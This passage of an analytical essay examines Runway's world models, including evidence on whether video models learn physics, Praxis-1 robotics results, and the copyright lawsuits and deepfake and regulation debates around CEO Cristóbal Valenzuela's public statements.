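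The third premise is true, but it does not support using video in particular. A camera records surfaces at roughly human scale, so footage of someone swallowing a pill does not show how the drug binds to a protein. AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from sequences and measured structures, and AI weather models learned from decades of atmospheric data. Both support Valenzuela's view that AI should learn from observations, not just text, but neither learned from video. His case is strongest in robotics, where a machine has to act on what its cameras show.

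The contrast between minds and worlds is also less sharp than Valenzuela makes it. A simulated street is of little use unless its pedestrians react to traffic, which is why Germanidis put human behavior on his list. The labs Valenzuela criticized also moved beyond language. When Runway released its first world model, The Decoder's *Runway unveils first general world model alongside major Gen-4.5 upgrades* reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, considered such models central to the company's plans for general intelligence.

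### The GWM models

Runway released GWM-1 in December 2025. It adapted Gen-4.5, its video generator at the time, to produce video frame by frame and respond to actions, which can be camera movements, robot commands or sound. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes three versions: Worlds for environments that a user can explore, Avatars for characters that hold a conversation, and Robotics for robot arms. Runway trained these as separate models and hoped to merge them, so the "general" in the name General World Model was still mostly an aim. At launch GWM-1 could generate up to two minutes of video, and Runway disclosed neither its training data nor performance metrics, as *Coherent, Interactive Worlds* noted.

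GWM Worlds 2 followed in September 2026, with sound and 720p video at 24 frames a second. The user starts with a picture and a text describing the place, the characters and "laws" such as gravity. After that, each action is a short text attached to a character or to the scene. For example, the W key might stand for "The character moves forward", and a second user could flood the room.

According to Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), the network generates each frame from the opening picture and text, the current actions and camera movement, and a limited number of recent frames. It discards older frames, which helps explain the imperfect long-term memory that Runway acknowledges. If a player puts a cup on a table, explores for long enough and comes back, neither the recent frames nor the opening picture shows that the cup was there. Very fast camera turns also degrade detail.

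A system that stores the scene as 3D geometry can keep the cup in place, although it still needs some way to make the cup fall. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, makes Marble, which generates navigable 3D worlds. World Labs co-founder Justin Johnson discussed both approaches in TWIML AI's *World Models and the Future of Spatial AI with Justin Johnson* (2026) and said there is still no established method.

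Runway tested control of GWM Worlds 2 by asking an AI agent to steer a simulated robot to a red flag, to a blue flag, and then to both in turn. The agent succeeded at all three tasks. This shows that the controls work in a simple scene, but it is little evidence that a world stays consistent for an hour.

The conversational version, now called Runway Characters, needs 37 milliseconds of computing per frame, just under the 42 that 24 frames a second allows. A character takes 1.75 seconds to start replying, while people in conversation typically take about a fifth of a second. The model animates a face from audio, so another system must supply the words. Simulating a person therefore still depends on the kind of AI that Valenzuela contrasts with his own.

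### Does predicting pixels teach physics?

A model could predict the next frame without learning any law of physics, by imitating similar scenes in its training data. Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested whether video models do this in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024). They trained diffusion models on up to three million simulated clips of simple shapes that moved at constant speed, collided or flew in an arc. Because they knew the exact laws, they could measure how far the generated motion departed from them.

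The models were nearly perfect at speeds within the range seen in training, but outside it their errors were around ten times larger or more, and neither bigger models nor more data fixed them. In one test, a model trained on red balls and blue squares was given a red square, which turned into a ball. Such errors suggest that the models were matching new cases to training examples. But they did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. When the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of physically wrong clips fell from 67% to 10%. This matters for Runway because a model trained on enough of the world's video would rarely be given something wholly unfamiliar.

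Saman Motamed and colleagues introduced the Physics-IQ benchmark in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025). They filmed 66 scenes with real objects, twice each from three angles, and had models continue each scene for five seconds. A score of 100% meant a model's clip matched the real footage as closely as a second take of the same experiment did. The best model scored about 30% and Runway's Gen-3 about 23%. OpenAI's Sora scored only 10%, although its clips were the hardest to tell from real ones. A few months later, the Chinese company Sand AI reported 56% for its model MAGI-1.

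By 2026 researchers were asking whether a robot that succeeds in a generated video also succeeds in reality. Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, tested this for Runway with eight policies, which are programs that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Each policy controlled a simulated arm inside GWM-Robotics, starting from photographs of real trials. About ten human graders watched each of the 1,450 simulations and rated the robot's progress. The policies' average scores in simulation correlated at 0.95 with their scores in the real trials. The graders also correctly identified the best and worst policies.

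This is the best evidence that Runway's models have learned something useful about physics, but it comes from only eight policies and one type of arm doing tabletop tasks. With so few policies, a standard calculation shows that the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.74 and 0.99. A high correlation also doesn't require accurate physics. If three policies succeeded 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality and 50%, 65% and 80% in simulation, the correlation would be perfect even though the simulator overstated every success rate by at least 20 percentage points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the ranking of the policies, not the accuracy of the success rates.

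Video world models have a known tendency to overstate a robot's success. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* warns that they can "self-correct" a failure into a success, because they do not treat the robot's action as the cause of what follows. In simulation, a gripper that narrowly misses a cup may lift it anyway, because most grippers in the training footage lifted theirs. Jeon, Ye and colleagues add in *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* that errors accumulate over long simulations. But *WorldGym*, like Runway, reports a high correlation between success in a video world model and success on real robots. Together these results suggest that predicting pixels teaches a model enough physics to compare robots on familiar tasks, but not enough to trust every simulated success.

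### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was long Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks generating pixels is the wrong way to build a world model. When OpenAI unveiled Sora in February 2024, he called the approach "wasteful and doomed to failure" as a way to model the world for action. He argues that most of a picture is unpredictable and irrelevant. A robot carrying a cup across a room needs the chair's location, but a pixel model also has to produce the carpet's texture and the leaves outside the window.

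LeCun proposes predicting a summary of the next frame instead. One network turns each frame x into a short list of numbers f(x), and another predicts f(next frame) from f(current frame) and the action. The summary can leave out details such as the carpet. But if f gave the same numbers for every frame, the prediction would always be right and useless, so engineers have to design the training to prevent this. In a 2025 comparison, Meta's V-JEPA 2, which used this method, took 16 seconds to plan a robot's next action, while a system based on NVIDIA's pixel-generating Cosmos took four minutes.

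That result is better evidence that predicting pixels is "wasteful" than that it is "doomed". Runway can answer that nobody knows in advance which details are irrelevant. A hairline crack in the cup is as faint as the carpet's texture, but it matters if the cup holds hot coffee. Pixel models also do much of their computation on compressed video, which reduces the waste. And the objection applies only to models used to guide action, since a game has to show the player a picture whatever the model predicts internally.

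### From video to robots

In November 2026 Runway released Praxis-1, which controls a robot by predicting video and movements together. Anyone can download it, modify it and sell products based on it. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports a 46.2% success rate over 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120, an NVIDIA benchmark. FLUX 3 Action scored 42.9%, Cosmos3 Nano 36.8% and π0.5 28.0%. If each model made as many attempts, the narrow lead over FLUX 3 Action could be luck, but the lead over π0.5 is too large for that. Praxis-1 also runs on a computer small enough to fit on the robot. This is progress for pixel prediction, but these results don't include a comparison with LeCun's method.

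Runway's commercial argument is that robot data is scarce and ordinary video is nearly unlimited. *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) compares two models that the company trained on different footage and then fine-tuned to place objects. The model first trained on web video missed the target by 16.1 cm on average, and the one first trained on video of human-operated robots missed by 16.0 cm. Robot footage therefore had no meaningful advantage in the first stage of training, though both models missed by about twice the width of a mug. Both also needed fine-tuning for the task, and the experiment does not establish how much robot data that stage requires.

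There are still few results on working hardware. Noble Machines, which makes a legged humanoid robot, gave the model thirty minutes of examples of handling planks in a warehouse. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model then cleared an untidy pile in six out of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. O'Shei also questions whether such models will cope when objects touch in ways the predicted video did not show.

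Valenzuela wants some of the next stage to happen in Chile. He and Matamala Ortiz visited in the late summer of 2026 to explore setting up a robotics laboratory there, according to GDA's *Inteligencia artificial y Chile* (2026), an editorial from the newspaper El Mercurio. They argued that Chile has the necessary talent, as well as industries such as mining, fish farming and agriculture that could use the results. *Los planes de Runway* (Olmos, 2026) reported that they met government officials in Santiago. The industries make technical sense because they involve mud, water and live fish, which tabletop tests leave out. But the laboratory was still a proposal, and the editorial both welcomed it and urged the authorities to help.

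### Commodity models and expensive research

This research is hard to reconcile with Valenzuela's October 2024 essay, in which he wrote that models were becoming commodities and that the era of AI companies was over. Runway raised $308 million in April 2025 and another $315 million less than a year later. Trend Hunter's *Runway Unveils GWM-1 World Model For Physical Simulation* (2026) linked the second round to the company's move into world models. Together, the two rounds made up nearly three quarters of the roughly $860 million Runway had raised by April 2026, at a valuation of $5.3 billion. Runway does not publish its research budget, but investors do not usually put this much money into a company if anyone can copy its main product.

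The commodity claim has held up well for ordinary video. In July 2026 Runway introduced a Media Router, which Sacra describes as choosing among models by quality, cost and speed. Customers who let software pick the supplier are treating models as interchangeable. Runway's free release of Praxis-1 also fits the claim, since the company can still charge for simulation and support.

World models are different because they do not yet work well enough to be interchangeable. Valenzuela's later position, that Runway should spend on new capabilities because older ones soon become cheap, applies to both. That strategy is reasonable, but it is an AI company's strategy. It also depends on the older business, because the record growth Valenzuela reported on Equity came from advertisers, brands and studios, not robot makers.

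### The 24-month forecast

In June 2025 Valenzuela predicted that media would become interactive and generated in real time within 24 months, or by June 2027. Runway's first attempt, the Game Worlds beta of August 2025, offered personalized stories with generated text and pictures. That December, GWM Worlds produced explorable video in real time. Developers can already build Runway Characters into their own products. Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (2026) extends the idea to apps and websites.

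The forecast came true early for the technology, but it is still far from true of what people watch and play. GWM Worlds 2 is a research preview, and Runway asks prospective users to fill out a form. The company says the model currently works better with actions written in advance than with live play, because a script can describe what the camera will see when it turns around. Live play is what would make it a new medium. A popular game or show built this way in the remaining six months would prove Valenzuela right.

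## Copyright, deepfakes and regulation

Runway's plan to train robots on ordinary video depends on footage that mostly belongs to other people. In the June 2025 interview with The Verge, Nilay Patel asked Valenzuela whether Runway might have to pay for the data its models learn from. Valenzuela replied that models are not databases and described them as students that learn patterns from data and use those patterns "to create something net new". He also compared Runway to a camera, which can make a great film or get its owner into trouble, and said "it's up to you how you want to use it."

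Together these remarks form a defense against copyright claims: the model doesn't keep the works it learned from, its output is new, and the person who makes an infringing clip is responsible for it.

### What Runway trained on

Patel asked Valenzuela, "Did you train on YouTube?" Without answering yes or no, Valenzuela said that Runway uses a variety of data sets and has agreements with some companies. He added that the company would probably never disclose how it trains because the field is so competitive.

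Companies often keep their training methods secret. But competitors would have learned little from Runway saying whether it had trained on YouTube videos, because the technology news site 404 Media had published an alleged list of its sources the previous July. An admission could also have helped the artists who were already suing the company.

404 Media obtained a spreadsheet that Runway employees allegedly used to pick videos for Gen-3. According to The Verge's *Runway’s AI video generator trained on thousands of scraped YouTube videos*, the spreadsheet includes channels belonging to Netflix, Disney and Nintendo, to individual creators, and to news outlets including The Verge. A former employee called the list "a company-wide effort to find good quality videos". Engadget's *AI video startup Runway reportedly trained on ‘thousands’ of YouTube videos* reports that the former employee said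 Runway downloaded the videos through proxy software to avoid detection, and that the material also included pirated films. The spreadsheet does not prove that Runway trained on every video in it.

Nine days before that report, Kahn wrote that Runway would describe Gen-3 Alpha's training data only as a proprietary mixture of publicly available and private data. "Publicly available" data could include YouTube videos, which anyone can watch but not necessarily download. YouTube referred Engadget to an earlier comment that such use would be a "clear violation" of its terms.

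### Students and databases

Valenzuela is largely right that models do not store their training data. Stable Diffusion, the image model Runway worked on in 2022, learned from about 2.3 billion images, and the model takes up about 4 gigabytes. That is less than two bytes per image, and storing the color of a single pixel normally takes three.

An image model can memorize a few of its training images, especially those that appear hundreds of times in the data. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion with the captions of 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in its training data. They generated 500 images per caption and found 109 near-copies, or about one for every 3,200 pictures. The rate for ordinary pictures is probably much lower, because the model is most likely to reproduce pictures that were heavily duplicated.

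Courts have disagreed about the legal meaning of memorization. In November 2025 an English judge ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the works it was trained on. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized.

Valenzuela's larger problem is that the copying happens before the model is finished. To train on a video, engineers download it, cut it into clips and compress them. Those downloads are copies under US law, regardless of what the model retains. Runway therefore needs a license or a defense such as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

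The US Copyright Office rejected the comparison with students in its May 2025 report on AI training. It said students cannot copy every book in a library just because they want to learn; they have to buy or borrow them. It added that people remember works imperfectly, while training starts from exact copies. In the report, which does not bind courts, the office concluded that some training is fair use and some is not. It said that using vast numbers of works commercially to make content that competes with them goes beyond fair use, especially if the developer obtained them illegally.

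A month later two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about whether training a model on books is like teaching schoolchildren to write. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup wrote that it was, and that the authors suing Anthropic might as well complain that the schoolchildren would produce competing works. He ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria called the comparison inapt because a single person can use a model to generate countless competing works. He still ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of market harm, but he warned that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

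Alsup's ruling is the more favorable one for AI companies, but it would not protect Runway if the company kept pirated films. Anthropic's case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement, according to Law360's *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI*.

### New pixels and old markets

Valenzuela told Patel that Runway's models create "net-new everything pixels". That is true of most clips, but a new image can still infringe copyright, as a hand-drawn picture of Darth Vader could. Courts ask whether a work is substantially similar to the protected expression in an earlier one, and style alone is not protected.

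404 Media also tested what the model could imitate. PetaPixel's *Runway Trained Its Video AI By Scraping Popular Photography YouTubers* (2024) shows a generated clip in the style of the photographer Benjamin Hardman and calls it "strikingly similar" to his own video. SiliconANGLE's *In latest AI training drama, Runway accused of using publicly available YouTube* objects that the prompts specifically asked for a copy and that the result was not identical. The test suggests that the model had learned something about Hardman's work, but it does not suggest that ordinary prompts return copies.

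New output can still harm the market for older work. Chhabria was concerned that a model could flood a market with competing works, even if they didn't resemble anyone's in particular. Valenzuela's Pixel Economy essay predicts such a flood, and a plaintiff could quote it. Valenzuela could answer that many of the new videos will come from people who could never have afforded a film crew, so those videos would not replace a sale. That argument is plausible for a teenager making a science fiction short, but less so for an advertiser who stops buying stock footage.

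Licensing is another disputed part of the market test. Valenzuela said Runway has formed partnerships to get data it needs, which suggests that at least some owners will license their data. The Copyright Office counts a workable licensing market against unlicensed copying. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argued in a brief in the OpenAI litigation that such markets already exist. But Alsup and Chhabria both refused to treat lost training fees as harm. Chhabria called the argument circular, because owners can lose those fees only if the law entitles them to payment.

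### Cameras and bootlegs

As an example of camera misuse, Valenzuela told Patel that he had bought films in Chile that someone had recorded off a theater screen. He said society responded with a norm against recording in theaters rather than a ban on cameras.

This example works against Runway, because the norm he approves of applies to whoever copies the film, and Runway does the copying when it trains a model. Holding users responsible for their clips doesn't settle whether Runway was entitled to download the videos used to train the model.

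The camera comparison is stronger when applied to what users make. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for recordings its customers made on Betamax machines, and in March 2026 it limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, has cited the 2026 ruling in its defense against copyright claims by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios reply that the ruling does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement.

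A video model also differs from a Betamax recorder because it can generate a picture of a superhero itself, whereas the recorder could only copy a program that someone else had broadcast. Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) describes how Hollywood studios built their suits against Midjourney and Minimax around such outputs. Runway's paid plans now include an image model from Minimax, one of the companies the studios sued.

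### The cases against Runway

A group of artists filed the oldest case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in January 2023 over the use of their images to train Stable Diffusion, and later added Runway as a defendant. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the next major hearing is on September 29, 2027. It will cover whether the artists can sue on behalf of a class and whether either side can win without a trial. The judge has not set a trial date.

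EVOX Productions, which photographs cars, sued Runway and others in July 2026 over about 104,000 pictures that it claims were in the data used to train Stable Diffusion. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), Runway argues that training was fair use, that the claims are too late, and that EVOX is trying to protect a photographic "look". Runway also says that it did not train the model. A hearing is due on January 11, 2027.

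That last argument is hard to reconcile with what Valenzuela, Runway's chief executive, wrote when the company released version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion in October 2022. He credited the model to Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power to retrain it. Runway may mean that someone else carried out the training, or may be referring to a different version.

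YouTube creators brought several more suits in 2026. In *Gardner v. Runway* (2026), a Los Angeles creator accuses the company of extracting videos without permission. iTiger's *YouTuber sues Runway AI in latest copyright class action over AI training* reports that he also alleges breaches of YouTube's terms and California's unfair competition law. According to AI Law Wiki's *Businessing LLC v Runway AI Inc*, a New York court has combined similar suits by Businessing LLC and Ace Cam.

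Their claims rest on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical barriers that protect copyrighted works. A company might break that law even if the training itself was fair use. A New York federal judge has refused to dismiss a proposed class action against Runway, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. The ruling means only that the allegations are sufficient for the case to continue. ByteDance failed to get a similar case dismissed in California, as Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports, and MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) describes the same result for Apple.

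Patel had asked whether Runway could survive financially if hundreds of YouTubers demanded payment, and Valenzuela did not answer. The act allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each time a barrier is bypassed. If a court found that Runway had done this for 100,000 videos and counted each video as one violation, damages would total $20 million to $250 million. The higher figure is more than a quarter of all the money Runway had raised by April 2026.

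Valenzuela also told Patel that it was a mistake to judge the whole industry by chatbots, because video works very differently. But Runway evidently expects the copyright cases about chatbots to affect video. In October 2026, it and Midjourney asked to file a 35-page brief supporting OpenAI and Microsoft against authors and news publishers. The two companies argue that generative AI drives human creativity and that the public benefits of training weigh strongly toward fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). A group of copyright professors and a group of AI startups supported the authors and publishers.

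The federal government supports OpenAI too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) cites a national interest in a competitive AI industry. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the government wants courts to judge training separately from outputs. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, broadly agrees with the government's argument. This approach could help Runway defend its training, but Runway could not use the camera comparison in that defense, because what users do with the model would be a separate question.

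### Seat belts and a faked actor

A deepfake is synthetic or altered footage that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. In August 2025, in Masters of Scale's *Hollywood’s hottest AI partner*, Bob Safian asked Valenzuela whether Runway was responsible for preventing deepfakes or was just a tool maker. Valenzuela answered with a comparison to cars, which society made safer with norms, seat belts and driver's licenses. He said the responsibility lies less with any one company than with "society as a whole".

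Seat belts are an awkward example for Valenzuela because, although society did build the safeguard collectively, it started with rules for the companies. US regulators required manufacturers to fit seat belts in new cars from 1968, and in 1984 New York became the first state to make people wear them.

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of an actor to Runway and asks for a clip of her recommending a fraudulent investment. Runway is in the best position to prevent the harm because it can see the photograph, the prompt and the account, and can refuse before the clip exists. A social network can remove the clip only after someone has posted it, and the police usually get involved once people have lost money. The actor can sue if she finds out who made it.

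The best argument for Valenzuela's view is that forgers can use other tools. Anyone can run Stable Diffusion at home without a filter, and no company will see the prompt. That is a good reason to give platforms, police and courts duties of their own, but Runway is still responsible for what its own service produces.

In practice, Runway has accepted more responsibility than Valenzuela's answer suggests. When it announced Gen-3 Alpha in June 2024, it promised an improved system for screening images and video, as well as provenance data, which is attached to a file and records how it was made. In October 2024 it introduced Act-One, which transfers a person's performance to a generated character, and said it would detect and block attempts to depict public figures.

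Both safeguards have limits. A filter for public figures may not recognize an actor with three small television roles, and users can retry after a blocked attempt. If a filter blocks 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Suspending the account after three blocked attempts would cut that to about 14%, at least until the person opened another account. Provenance data helps honest users show how they made a video, but it disappears when someone records the screen or uploads the clip to a site that strips it out. Its absence therefore doesn't show whether a video is AI-generated.

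### Does it matter if the video is real?

Near the end of the conversation, Safian asked whether people would be able to tell a real video call from a generated one. Valenzuela asked in return whether it would matter if he himself were generated. He gave the example of a personal tutor who demonstrates a physics experiment on screen. He said the student wouldn't care whether the tutor was real, because "I just learned something."

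The student would care whether the experiment was real. Video models can produce convincing clips in which objects move incorrectly, as the Physics-IQ results showed. A generated demonstration can illustrate a law of physics that someone has already checked, but it is not evidence for that law.

Valenzuela said that if someone joins a Zoom call and pretends to be a real person, "There should be some disclosure of sorts", although he called this a social norm. He argued that film viewers already know from the setting that what they see is not real. Safian pointed out that a video can also reach him without that context. The faked actor's clip would circulate this way, and Valenzuela's examples of the theater and the video call do not cover it.

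He also argued that people get used to new media, citing the story that an early audience ran from the Lumière brothers' film of an arriving train. The panic is probably a legend, but even if it happened, viewers could learn that a train on a screen never hits anyone. They can't learn a similar rule about clips of actors, because some are real and some are not. More exposure may just teach them to doubt genuine footage too. Safian had earlier mentioned legal experts who worry that courts will find video evidence harder to trust.

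### Rules on use and rules on development

Valenzuela told Patel that AI companies should prevent some uses of the technology and try to have "systems of regulation and safety on top". The Ankler introduced its interview with him that summer by reporting that he believes regulation will "stifle" innovation.

The two statements are compatible if he supports rules on how people use AI, such as a law against deepfake fraud, but opposes rules on how companies develop it, such as a requirement to license training data. The phrase "on top" and his preference for a norm in theaters over a ban on cameras both suggest this reading. The Ankler's headline quotes him as saying "You take the responsibility", which also fits if "you" means the user.

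The distinction between rules on use and rules on development is a possible reading of Valenzuela's comments. He didn't draw it in either interview, and his car example doesn't fit it neatly, because a seat belt requirement is a rule about the product. The distinction would also suit Runway, since rules on use mostly apply to its customers and rules on development apply to the company.

Lawmakers have used both approaches. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It puts no duty on the companies that make the models, but the European Union's AI Act requires them to mark synthetic video in a form that software can detect. Such a rule would probably not stifle Runway much, since the company voluntarily promised provenance data in 2024, and it would also bind competitors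 that had made no such promise.

Valenzuela's worry is more convincing about training data. Google owns YouTube and has confirmed that it uses YouTube videos to train its video model. If every developer needed permission, Google would already have access to an enormous library, while a smaller company would have to negotiate with thousands of owners. Strict licensing could therefore protect creators but also strengthen the largest AI companies.

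The Ankler's headline also quotes Valenzuela's question "What's ethical AI?" Moonvalley, an AI video startup, offers one answer by training its model on licensed footage. Licensing doesn't settle what happens to film workers or whether the people on screen agreed, so the question is fair, though it would carry more weight if Runway disclosed its own training data.

Valenzuela has said little about the more extreme fears of AI. When Safian asked for his vision of a utopian future with AI, he said people had always associated the technology with *Terminator*, *Black Mirror* and HAL 9000, which he called "just science fiction". He acknowledged people would misuse AI and said society would work around it, but he did not address researchers' arguments about catastrophic risk.
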